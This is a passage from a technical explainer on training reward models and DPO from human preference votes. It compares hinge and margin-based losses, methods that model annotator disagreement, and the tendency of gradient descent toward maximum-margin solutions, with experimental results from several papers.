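Counting violations ignores their size, so a misclick on an obvious pair counts the same as a misclick on a close one. Hinge loss would penalize the misclick on the obvious pair more, because it grows with the gap between the two responses' scores.

The method also needs fewer labels, because people label only the pairs on which the surviving reward models disagree. When all the labels are correct, the number needed grows roughly with the logarithm of one divided by the target error rate. Reaching 1% error then takes about twice as many labels as reaching 10%, compared with about ten times as many when pairs are chosen at random. The proof assumes that some reward model in the original set agrees with every correct label.

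Xie and colleagues can't list every possible neural network, so they search for a group of 16 that pass the test. The search needs a smooth objective, and a count of agreements isn't smooth, so they replace each yes-or-no agreement with a logistic curve. This gives the Bradley-Terry formula again, but they use it only to help with the computation, without assuming that it describes how people choose.

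The researchers tested batch cutting in simulation against training on the Bradley-Terry model. A program labeled pairs of robot movements according to a known reward, and the researchers flipped a set share of the labels. On a task where a cart has to swing up and balance a pole, planning with the true reward scored 149. With no labels flipped, Bradley-Terry training scored 143 and batch cutting 138. With 30% flipped, Bradley-Terry training fell to 43 and batch cutting to 111. On a walking task, the same change lowered Bradley-Terry training from 444 to 277 and batch cutting from 459 to 417. Setting batch cutting's tolerance to zero caused a large drop on the walking task when 20% of labels were flipped, while a tolerance of 30% did little harm.

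The experimental conditions favoured batch cutting. In the main comparison, its tolerance matched the true flip rate, which a developer wouldn't normally know. The simulated annotator was equally likely to be wrong on close and obvious pairs, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes are more likely on close pairs. Batch cutting also used 16 networks while the other method used three, so the results don't isolate the effect of the loss.

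The guarantee also fails easily when mistakes occur at random. If each label has an independent 20% chance of being false, about 32% of ten-label batches will contain more than two false labels. With a 20% tolerance, one such batch is enough to eliminate the true reward model. Xie and colleagues used up to 120 batches on the walking task when labels were noisy. To make the guarantee hold over that many batches, a developer would need to set the tolerance far above the average error rate, and would then learn less from each batch.

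### Does a low loss guarantee a good ranking?

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) make the stronger claim that without margins, a low training loss guarantees nothing about the ranking. They measure success by ranking error, the proportion of labels for which the model puts the wrong response first. Training can't minimise this proportion directly, because it jumps when a pair switches order and is flat everywhere else. Developers instead minimise a smooth loss and hope that the ranking error falls too.

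Standard results justify that hope for a model with unlimited flexibility. Mohri and Zhong consider a restricted family of models, such as neural networks of a particular design. They want a guarantee that if a model's loss is close to the lowest its family can achieve, its ranking error is also close to the lowest.

Mohri and Zhong's counterexample needs only one pair of responses. Everyone prefers B to A, but the two are so similar that no model in the family can score them more than 0.01 apart. The best model puts B ahead by 0.01 and has a logistic loss of 0.688. A model that gives every response a score of zero has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 higher, but its ranking error is 100% rather than 0% because a tie counts as a choice of A. If the largest possible gap shrinks further, the difference in loss approaches zero while the difference in ranking error stays at 100 percentage points.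 Any guarantee that covers every such case must therefore allow a ranking error of 100%. The result doesn't depend on how ties are counted, since a model that put A ahead by 0.005 would also rank the pair wrongly and have nearly the same loss.

It is less clear how far this applies to language models. Mohri and Zhong argue that neural networks fit the description because they give nearly identical inputs nearly identical scores. But they also prove that driving ordinary DPO's logistic loss to zero produces a perfect ranking if the dataset is finite, its labels are certain and consistent, and the model can rank every pair correctly and scale up its outputs freely. The two results can't apply to the same family of models, because a model that can rank a pair correctly and scale up its outputs isn't confined to gaps of 0.01. Real fine-tuning lies between these cases. Mohri and Zhong point out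 that developers often use low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights and so limits how wide the gaps can become.

Their remedy is to subtract a margin γ from the gap before applying the loss. The logistic loss becomes log(1 + exp(γ − z)). With γ set to 1, every misranked pair costs at least 1.31, compared with 0.69 before, so the ranking error can't exceed the average loss divided by 1.31. For a single pair, their theorem then says

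excess ranking error ≤ (excess loss)/1.31 + remainder,

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest value that the family can achieve. The remainder is the lowest achievable loss divided by 1.31, minus the lowest achievable ranking error.

The remainder is the weak point. It is 0.994 for the pair with a maximum gap of 0.01, so the guarantee allows almost total error in the case meant to show that a margin is needed. The same derivation also works without a margin, with 0.69 in place of 1.31. Mohri and Zhong's impossibility proof concerns guarantees without a remainder, but their positive theorem for the shifted loss includes one, so the two results together don't establish that a margin is necessary.

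Divided votes weaken the guarantee further. The counterexample uses a pair whose label is certain, and the remainder vanishes only when labels are certain and the model can comfortably reach the margin. If people split 70 to 30 and γ is 1, the remainder is 0.54 even for a model that can produce any gap. Choosing the wrong winner on that pair raises the ranking error from 30% to 70%, an increase of 0.4, which is smaller than the remainder. The guarantee therefore does not establish that the model has picked the majority's choice.

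Ranking error is also the wrong measure for anyone who wants the scores to reflect disagreement. On the 7 to 3 pair, it is 30% whether the gap between the scores is 0.01 or 50, so no theorem about ranking error can show how well a loss records the vote.

Unlike the hinge loss, the shifted logistic loss distorts the preference share without erasing it. With a margin of 1, its best gap is 1.43 for a 7 to 3 split and 3.10 for a 9 to 1 split. The usual formula would convert these gaps to 81% and 96% instead of 70% and 90%, but a developer who knew the margin could recover the true shares.

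### Margins scaled to the difference in meaning

A fixed margin requires the same separation between two paraphrases as between a correct answer and a dangerous one. Mohri and Zhong's structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning. A separate model converts each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the margin is a constant τ times the distance between the two lists. In one experiment, τ was about 3.4, which made the average margin 0.7, the same as the fixed margin they used for SimPO, a rival method. Two responses at a distance of 0.4 then get a margin of 1.36, and near-paraphrases at a distance of 0.02 get 0.07.

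Mohri and Zhong also recommend losses that rise faster when a model misses the margin, because these leave a smaller remainder in the theorem when the model can't produce wide gaps. If the largest possible gap is 1 and the margin is 2, the remainder is at least 0.67 for the hinge loss and only 0.30 for its cube. However, these losses are also more sensitive to individual labels. A label that contradicts a gap of 3 adds about 3 to the total under the ordinary logistic loss and 64 under the cubic hinge loss.

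They tested SA-DPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels come from an AI model. They labeled the half of the test pairs whose responses were closer in meaning "ambiguous", and also reported results for the most ambiguous fifth separately. The table gives the share of pairs that each method ranked correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Distinct pairs | Ambiguous pairs | Most ambiguous fifth |
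|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.766 | 0.716 | 0.590 |
| SimPO | 0.780 | 0.722 | 0.650 |
| SA-DPO | 0.790 | 0.734 | 0.700 |

The improvement from 0.650 to 0.700 on the hardest pairs is well outside the variation between runs. But it's harder to attribute that improvement to smaller margins on similar responses, because plain DPO has no margin on any pair and did worst on the hardest ones. "Ambiguous" here means only that the two responses are close in meaning. Each label comes from one AI judgement, so the experiment can't show how the method handles pairs on which people disagree.

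A second test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a smaller dataset, Argilla DPO-Mix-7k. SA-DPO ranked 79.8% of distinct pairs and 74.6% of ambiguous pairs correctly, compared with 77.4% and 72.7% for DPO. Mohri and Zhong also had both models answer 200 new prompts, and an automatic judge preferred the SA-DPO model's answers 58.5% of the time. The margin of error with 200 prompts is about seven percentage points, so the advantage is probably real but could be small.

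In an experiment on synonyms, Mohri and Zhong built 100 pairs of responses that had the same meaning but slightly different wording. DPO training ended at a loss of 0.17 and SA-DPO at 0.003, which they present as evidence that the adaptive margin keeps the model from learning false differences between synonyms. But the average score gap was 1.70 under DPO and 6.32 under SA-DPO, even though responses with the same meaning should have nearly equal scores. The adaptive margin should also be close to zero on such pairs, which makes the two loss formulas almost identical, so something else in the training probably caused the difference.

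On HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons released by Anthropic, DPO reached an accuracy of 71.6% with a margin of 1, IPO 94.5% and the cubic hinge loss 99.7%. Mohri and Zhong don't state whether they measured these on the training pairs or on held-out ones. The figures are probably for training pairs, because they describe the results in terms of how well training converged and report held-out accuracies of 59% to 80% on the other datasets.

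The distinction changes what 99.7% means. If people split 70 to 30 on a typical pair and the dataset records one vote, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice will match only 70% of new labels. A held-out accuracy of 99.7% would require annotators who almost never disagree or make mistakes. On training data, it would mean the model had fitted nearly every label, including mistakes and minority votes. DPO's 71.6% could then be the better result, because the labels it fails to match might mostly be those mistakes and minority votes. Only a test on new votes could show which model had learned more about people's preferences.

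### Smaller margins on controversial pairs

Mohri and Zhong briefly suggest that assigning smaller margins to controversial pairs could reduce the distortion that arises when training combines diverse preferences into one score. They don't test the idea, and distance in meaning is a poor measure of controversy. The two responses about physically disciplining pets are far apart in meaning, so SA-DPO would require a wide gap for a pair that divides annotators.

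A developer would need a direct measure of disagreement, and the obvious one is the vote count. With a margin of m, the average hinge loss is lowest when the gap between the two responses' scores is m, whatever the size of the majority. If p is the share of votes for the preferred response, setting m to log(p/(1 − p)) would therefore produce exactly the same gaps as the logistic loss. This requires several votes on each pair, which most public preference datasets don't provide.

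## The case for modelling the people who disagree

A margin set from the vote count makes the scores reflect how annotators split, but each response still gets a single score, which can't show that one group loves it and another rejects it. A third approach models the annotators as well as the responses. Developers can estimate how much opinions of a response vary, train several reward models and combine their votes, or predict how particular people would judge the response.

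### Two even splits

With a single score per response, a 5 to 5 split over two nearly identical greetings looks the same as a 5 to 5 split over the physical discipline of pets. Separate scores for each annotator would distinguish the two. All ten score gaps would be close to zero for the greetings, while for the pets five might be +4 and five −4. The average gap is zero either way, but on pets the chatbot might explain both views or ask what the user thinks.

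A single score can also hide how strongly a minority objects. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 90% of people score one response 1 and another 0.5. The remaining 10% find the first response offensive and score it −10, but also give the other 0.5. If each person votes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the offensive response wins about 56% of votes and DPO favours it, although its average score is −0.1 and the other's is 0.5. (The averages make sense only if one person's −10 can be compared with another's 1, which votes alone don't establish.)

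### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three possible goals for a model once its developer knows that people disagree.

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable answer, perhaps within one response. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. Deciding what counts as reasonable is the hard part, because too generous a definition makes weak claims look as credible as strong ones. An earlier system combined the outputs of several community-specific models, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to produce the range of answers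 directly.

Steerable pluralism means the model can answer faithfully from a given perspective, such as a school of ethics or a particular culture. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as steerable pluralism, since it steers the model towards one user's values. Developers have to choose which perspectives to allow, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined perspectives can lead to stereotypes.

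Distributional pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as a chosen population would. If half the population rejects all physical discipline of pets, the model should give that answer half the time. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it means the model also repeats harmful opinions as often as the population holds them. It is also unclear which population a general chatbot should match.

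### A mean and a spread for each response

One way to record disagreement is to give each response a mean score r and a standard deviation s, which measures how widely judgements of it vary. Each judgement is a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. If the draws for A and B are independent, then

P(A wins) = Φ((r_A − r_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for every response. Suppose A's mean is 1 and B's is 0. If both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of the time, and if both are 3, it wins 59%. A Bradley-Terry model can represent the second result only by moving the two scores closer together.

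Comparisons alone can't show which spread is right. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves the fraction inside Φ unchanged, so the predicted votes don't change either. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about a Bradley-Terry model whose noise varies by prompt, where the multiplier can also differ between prompts. The votes therefore can't show that pet discipline is more divisive than greetings. An even split is the least informative about the spreads, because equal means make the fraction zero whatever the spreads are.

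Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fix the scale by asking a second kind of question. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of a yes, the model implies

q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂)/s).

Applying the inverse of Φ to q₁ and q₂ gives two numbers, z₁ and z₂, with r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂. Subtracting one equation from the other removes r, so

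s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response that passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that passes them 63% and 37% of the time also has a mean of 0, but its standard deviation is 3. Both responses are average overall, but opinions of the second vary much more.

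One language model feeds two small output layers, one for the mean and one for the variance. Fang and colleagues add a loss on the threshold labels to the ordinary loss on soft preference labels. They compared this method with Bradley-Terry training on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each pair. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

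| Training method | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: Brier | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 0.244 | 85.1% | 0.141 |
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 0.203 | 87.1% | 0.130 |
| Mean and spread, no thresholds | 78.3% | 0.178 | 88.2% | 0.119 |
| Thresholds from a reward model | 82.9% | 0.151 | 88.0% | 0.129 |
| Thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 0.164 | 88.8% | 0.117 |

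Soft labels beat majority labels here, and the thresholds help a lot on MultiPref but little on HelpSteer2. On PPE-P, a second benchmark, the gain over soft-label Bradley-Terry training was at most 1.4 percentage points for this model. Without thresholds, the extra flexibility of modelling both a mean and a spread can lower scores. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on a third dataset, HelpSteer3, scored 65.7% on RewardBench with the mean-and-spread version, compared with 69.1% with soft-label Bradley-Terry. Adding thresholds to the mean-and-spread version raised its score to between 70.0% and 71.6%.

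It is less clear that modelling disagreement caused these gains. The threshold labels came not from the annotators but from AI systems that are strong judges. The reward model that supplied one set of labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench. The new method therefore had better supervision that the Bradley-Terry models lacked, and a fair test would give them the same labels. Because each response has one AI grade, the fitted spread may also partly measure how hard that grade is to predict. Fang and colleagues discarded pairs that split exactly in half, so the experiment provides no evidence about the 5 to 5 cases.

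Developers can still use the spread to avoid divisive responses, by ranking responses by a low percentile of the distribution instead of the mean. The 10th percentile is r − 1.28s, so the two average responses above would score −1.28 and −3.84. When Fang and colleagues picked the best of several responses this way, lower percentiles gave better results than higher ones, although the judge was again a reward model. However, developers can't tell from a large s whether opinions form two camps or a continuous range, or who holds them.

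### A set of reward models that vote

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Daniel Halpern and colleagues, replaces the single reward model with a small set of reward models whose weights add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. In practice, developers would aim for a low average squared difference between these two numbers.

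A weighted set of reward models can match some votes that no single Bradley-Terry score fits. In the earlier example with a consistent order, 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer A to C. Three reward models reproduce these votes exactly if one ranks the responses A, B, C with weight 0.4, another ranks them B, A, C with weight 0.3, and the third ranks them C, A, B with weight 0.3. They cannot reproduce a cycle in which every majority is 70%, because no mixture of consistent rankings can push all three majorities in a cycle above two thirds.

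A small set of reward models is enough for a good approximation. Suppose a developer could draw k annotators at random and train one reward model to copy each annotator's preferences perfectly. For a pair with preference share p, the expected squared error would be p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, the typical error would therefore be at most ten percentage points. But Halpern and colleagues prove that, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general, even for a single prompt with known preference shares.

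They therefore build the set one model at a time. They train the first reward model on soft labels, then measure how far its votes are from the observed shares. If it votes for A and only 70% of annotators do, the error is −0.3, which pushes the next model towards B. After adding each model, they recalculate all the weights to minimise the remaining error.

Halpern and colleagues trained sets of eight reward models on four datasets, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single model on new prompts, and the improvement tapered off at around six. The reward models in a set ranked responses differently.

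But the single model in this comparison could only vote for A or B. On a 7 to 3 pair, it predicts 100% for the majority's choice and has a squared error of 0.09. A Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 0.85 predicts 70% and has no error. The experiment shows that a few voting models can represent a split, but not that they predict it better than a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels.

The stronger reason to use a set of reward models is that developers can train a separate language model on each one. They can then show the user all the answers, separately or merged into one; let the user choose a model; or pick a model at random according to the weights. These options correspond roughly to Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism, respectively. A single score doesn't allow this, even with the right gap, because it doesn't separate the viewpoints that produced the split.

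The set still does not distinguish the greetings from the pets, because half the weight is on each side for both pairs and calibration does not depend on how far apart the scores are.

### Predicting particular people

If the dataset records who cast each vote, developers can model individual annotators. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) does this for a related task, rating how toxic online comments are. Its dataset contains 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators. The model predicts an annotator's rating by combining representations of the comment, the annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to.

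The person deploying the system then fills a jury, typically with twelve seats, and can specify each juror's characteristics. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many randomly drawn juries of the same composition and reports the median result. It also shows how often the verdict changed between juries and how each juror voted.

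Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. The moderators' juries differed from the dataset's own mix of annotators, and this changed 14% of classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled ratings. The same design could predict votes on preference pairs, but the data would have to identify who cast each vote.

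*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) models groups of annotators instead, and infers the groups from their votes. The algorithm starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that makes that person's votes most probable. It then retrains each reward model on its annotators' votes, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

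For example, suppose 90% of people score response A at 1 and response B at 0, and 10% score them the other way round. If we ignore the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, maximising the average reward means always writing A, which leaves the minority with 0. Maximising the lowest group's reward means writing each response half the time, so both groups get 0.5. The result would be the same if the minority were 1%.

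To identify the worst-off group, this rule needs a common zero point and unit for the groups' scores, which developers have to choose because the votes don't supply them. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted votes unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off. For example, if the minority's scores were 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, under the same rule the model would always write A.

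A reward model trained on pooled preferences can predict a minority's preferences badly. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate two groups of users with different preferences and varied the groups' relative sizes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model correctly predicted 72% of its choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than chance.

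The evidence for their remedy is weaker. On the same pair of groups, the max-min model's answers beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. A model trained on a single reward won 56% and 52% of the time with equal groups, and 55% and 45% with a 10 to 1 imbalance. Each figure comes from 50 test prompts, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Real users are also unlikely to fall into two groups as cleanly as simulated ones. *MPO* (2025) reports that the method can be unstable in training and takes a lot of compute because it needs several reward models.

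### What anonymous votes leave open

The main technical objection, raised earlier, is that binary comparisons may not reveal what kinds of annotators exist. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices between two responses identify only the share of annotators who chose each one. An even split is compatible with at least three explanations, and only further questions can distinguish them.

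| Reason for the 5 to 5 split | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, changes answer | Chooses "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps have fixed views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking people the same question twice shows how much of their disagreement is stable. Saravanan and colleagues measure the stable part as twice the difference between the rate at which two people disagree and the rate at which one person changes answer. This measure is 1 for the two camps and 0 in the other rows. Allowing people to abstain then separates indifference from wavering. If 70% of people firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, two people chosen at random disagree 42% of the time and nobody changes answer, so the stable part is 0.84.

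These questions cost more than ordinary labels. Saravanan and colleagues' simulation used 512 anonymous votes per question, whereas real preference datasets have only a handful. The method also assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their stable views are accounted for. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which would make a passing choice look like a stable view.

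Collecting feedback on three options instead of two can also help. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues that reaches a similar conclusion about DPO and recommends this kind of feedback. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that pairwise data are not enough to learn how people's opinions of different responses are correlated, but that asking for the best of three responses is enough.

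Linking each person's votes can also help, without any new kind of question. It can distinguish the two populations in which every pair splits evenly. If half the people rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. If people rank the responses at random, only a third of those who prefer A to B also prefer B to C. The objection is therefore strongest against methods that use anonymous votes, such as the calibrated set. Halpern and colleagues accept this. They aim only to find a set that matches the votes, and they don't claim that its members correspond to real groups of people.

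### Too few votes per person

Linking votes to the people who cast them helps only if each person casts enough. Gordon and colleagues had at least 20 ratings from every annotator, and their model fills gaps in an annotator's ratings by learning from others in the same groups. But a new chatbot user may have expressed only a few preferences, or none.

One reply is to learn the possible preferences from everyone's data and use the new person's votes only to weight them. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this without retraining the language model. They take the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair and subtract one from the other. They then find the main directions along which these differences vary and treat each direction as a separate reward. For a new user,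 they weight each direction in proportion to exp(−loss), where the loss measures how badly the direction predicts a small sample of that user's votes.

Some directions captured preferences that a single score missed. With a 2-billion-parameter model, a single trained reward matched 69% of labels about humour, while the best of the top 100 directions matched 96%. For user-friendliness, the figures were 51% and 80%. The higher figures are the best of 100 attempts on the test data, so they overstate what the method would achieve for a real user, but chance alone wouldn't produce gains this large from about 80 examples. Finding the right direction from five or ten votes is harder, and the method would still work poorly for a person whose preferences fit none of the directions.

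### Who chooses the groups, and the answer

Grouping people by age, gender or nationality can provide more data per group, but Halpern and colleagues argue that such traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that the diversity that matters for learning is variation in preferences that could change which response the model recommends. It also finds that demographic variety doesn't guarantee this variation, since groups that differ in age can still have the same preferences.

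Developers who group people by their votes don't need demographic labels, but they still choose how many groups to look for. Gordon and colleagues model individuals, so they don't have to assume that everyone in a group shares one opinion, and they use group membership mainly to select jurors. This reduces the risk of stereotyping, but someone still has to decide who belongs on the jury.

An accurate model of disagreement also does not determine what the chatbot should say. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that the central statistical challenge is deciding what to estimate before fitting a richer model. For the question about pets, a developer might follow the majority, protect the group that objects most, adapt to the user or present both views. Each choice needs a justification beyond the votes. Halpern and colleagues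 suggest that on highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than any single viewpoint.

Gordon and colleagues reply that training on majority labels already chooses whose views count, by giving the largest group in the dataset control over every answer. Their jury makes that choice visible and lets people change it without collecting new data. This is a good argument for keeping annotators' votes and identities, but it doesn't show that the people choosing the jury will choose well, or that those affected will accept their choice.

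## When the two treatments give the same result

Most developers have only one label per pair, don't know which annotator gave it, and train a model with far more adjustable weights than there are labels. Under these conditions, the choice between the logistic and hinge losses can matter less than it did for the ten annotators who split 7 to 3. The two losses push a new model in the same direction at the start of training, and under some conditions they eventually produce the same ranking. Most real training stops between these two points, where the losses differ most.

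### A single label has no best gap

Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and the developer asks one person, who picks A. The logistic loss on this pair keeps falling as the gap z grows. If training follows the gradient of the loss continuously, the gap takes time z + exp(z) − 1 to grow from 0 to z. In these units, the predicted chance of a vote for A reaches 70% at time 2.2, 90% at 10, 99% at 103 and 99.9% at 1,005. Training slows down but never stops, and nothing in the loss marks 70% as the right answer. If the one annotator had picked B, the predicted chance of a vote for A would fall towards zero.

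The missing information can only come from other pairs. A model that has to give a thousand similar pairs the same gap can still recover the 70%, but a flexible model can instead use any small difference between the pairs to fit each label separately. An 8-billion-parameter model has 200,000 weights for every pair in a dataset of 40,000. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that even a plain weighted sum with more weights than training examples can usually reproduce every label in infinitely many ways.

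Preference data are separable when some setting of the model's weights ranks every labelled pair as recorded. The model can then satisfy every hard constraint, and training can bring the logistic loss as close to zero as the developer likes. Both treatments reproduce the recorded labels, including minority votes and mistakes, so they can differ only in how they score new pairs.

### How the logistic loss finds the widest margin

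In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that for a weighted sum, this difference disappears in the long run. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step down the slope of the loss, makes them grow without limit. But their proportions settle down, and they settle on the proportions that a hard-margin support vector machine would choose. In symbols, the weights after t steps are

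w(t) = ŵ·log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly,

where ŵ is the smallest set of weights that gives every pair a gap of at least 1.

This happens because once all the gaps are large, each pair's influence on the weight updates is roughly proportional to exp(−z), where z is the pair's gap. A pair with a gap of 10 then has about 150 times the influence of a pair with a gap of 15. If the weights double, the gaps become 20 and 30, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually only the pairs with the smallest gaps have any noticeable influence, and these are the support vectors, which lie exactly on the margin in the constraint treatment.

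The earlier example with accuracy and brevity shows how vote counts lose their influence. One label required 2w₁ − w₂ > 0 and the other required 2w₂ − w₁ > 0. The smallest weights that give both pairs a gap of at least 1 are w₁ = w₂ = 1. Suppose nine people voted on the first pair, all for A, and only one person voted on the second. The constraints don't change, so the hard-margin solution is still w₁ = w₂ = 1. Under the logistic loss, the gap for the first pair stays larger than the gap for the second by about log 9, or 2.2. That difference is large relative to gaps of 5.2 and 3 but small relative to gaps of 22.2 and 20, so the ratio of the two weights approaches 1 as the gaps grow.

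In the limit, the logistic scores are a multiple of the hard-margin scores. Reinforcement learning divides the scores by β, so a developer who tunes β could get the same language model from either method.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The score is a weighted sum, and the data are separable.
- The loss is smooth, always decreasing, and has a tail that shrinks exponentially, as the logistic loss does.
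- Training uses plain gradient descent with a small enough fixed step and no penalty on large weights.

The solution that training reaches depends on the algorithm, though not on the starting point. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight, leads to a different solution, and developers commonly train language models with Adam or a close relative. The known results for neural networks are weaker. Vardi describes proofs that some networks approach a solution that satisfies the necessary conditions for a maximum margin, though its margin may not be the maximum. These proofs require that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Networks with skip connections, which language models use, don't meet this condition, and Vardi calls their behaviour poorly understood.

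Convergence to the maximum-margin solution is also slow. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from that solution usually shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving the distance that remains after a thousand steps takes about a million. Meanwhile, the ranking may still be improving while the loss on held-out pairs gets worse, because the gap on any pair the model misranks keeps growing in the wrong direction. A developer who checks only ranking accuracy would not notice that the predicted probabilities had become too extreme.

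### How close real training comes

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) applies the theorem to DPO. It assumes that training changes the model so little that each gap changes linearly with the weights. Each preference pair can then be described by a list of features, one per weight, that measure how much a small change in that weight would widen the gap. If the pairs are separable in those features, DPO moves toward the maximum-margin solution, and a small set of pairs determines the direction in which the model changes.

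To test this, they added up how much each of 1,000 preference pairs influenced the model during training. If all pairs had equal influence, the top 10% would account for 10% of the total.

| Model | Training data | Share of the top 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | HH-RLHF | 11% after 1 epoch, 29% after 100, 40% after 1,000 |
| GPT-2 Medium | HH-RLHF | 11% after 1 epoch, 32% after 100, 44% after 1,000 |
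| Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | 12% after 1 epoch, 42% after 2, 52% after 3 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 11% after 1 epoch, 40% after 2, 44% after 3 |

After one epoch, or one pass through the data, the pull on the model is spread almost evenly across the pairs, so a model trained that briefly is far from the limit. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta trained its reward models for a single epoch because longer training led to overfitting. On the first pass, the model has not yet seen each pair's label, so the average push from the label is the real preference share minus the predicted one. By the second pass, the model may have partly memorized the label, and it can then learn the answer without learning how often people give it.

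The later figures are harder to interpret. The theorem predicts concentration, but a perfectly calibrated model can show it too. Suppose every pair splits 90 to 10 and the model predicts that split correctly. The 10% of labels that record the minority's choice each exert a pull of 0.9, and the other 90% each exert a pull of 0.1. The minority labels then account for exactly half the total pull, close to the 52% measured for Llama 3.

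Even the longest runs seem to be well short of the limit. Sasaki and Sato calculated in a separate test on 100 pairs that at most 14 could be support vectors for GPT-2 Small and at most 11 for GPT-2 Medium. At the limit, the top ten pairs would therefore account for at least 71% and 91% of the pull. The table's 40% and 44% come from a larger set of pairs, so the comparison is rough, but 1,000 epochs clearly weren't enough to reach the limit. The average difference in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses did widen, growing for GPT-2 Medium from 11.7 after one epoch to 54 after 100 and 129 after 1,000.

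The theorem describes a tendency that strengthens with repeated passes over the data. It doesn't show that ordinary preference training already gives the same result as a support vector machine.

### What stops the drift

A penalty on large weights gives the logistic loss a finite minimum even when every label looks certain. Soudry and colleagues point out that the result is then generally not the maximum-margin solution, although it approaches that solution as the penalty shrinks to zero. The resulting gap is finite but not necessarily correct. If the developer adds (λ/2)z² to the loss on a single vote for A, the predicted chance of such a vote is 70% when λ is 0.35, 84% when it is 0.1 and 97% when it is 0.01. These figures depend only on λ, so they would be the same if the real share were 95%.

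A penalty recovers the vote share only when it forces the model to use the same weights for different pairs. The penalty is then smaller if the model learns one pattern that explains a thousand votes than if it stores three hundred exceptions. Early stopping works similarly if the model learns the common pattern before the exceptions. Both methods need tuning against new votes, since the training labels can't show when the model has started to memorise them.

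Contradictory labels stop the drift more directly, because a pair with votes on both sides has a finite best gap however flexible the model is. This is a strong reason to collect several votes on at least some pairs and record each vote, since reducing them to a majority label can make the data separable again.

### One family of losses

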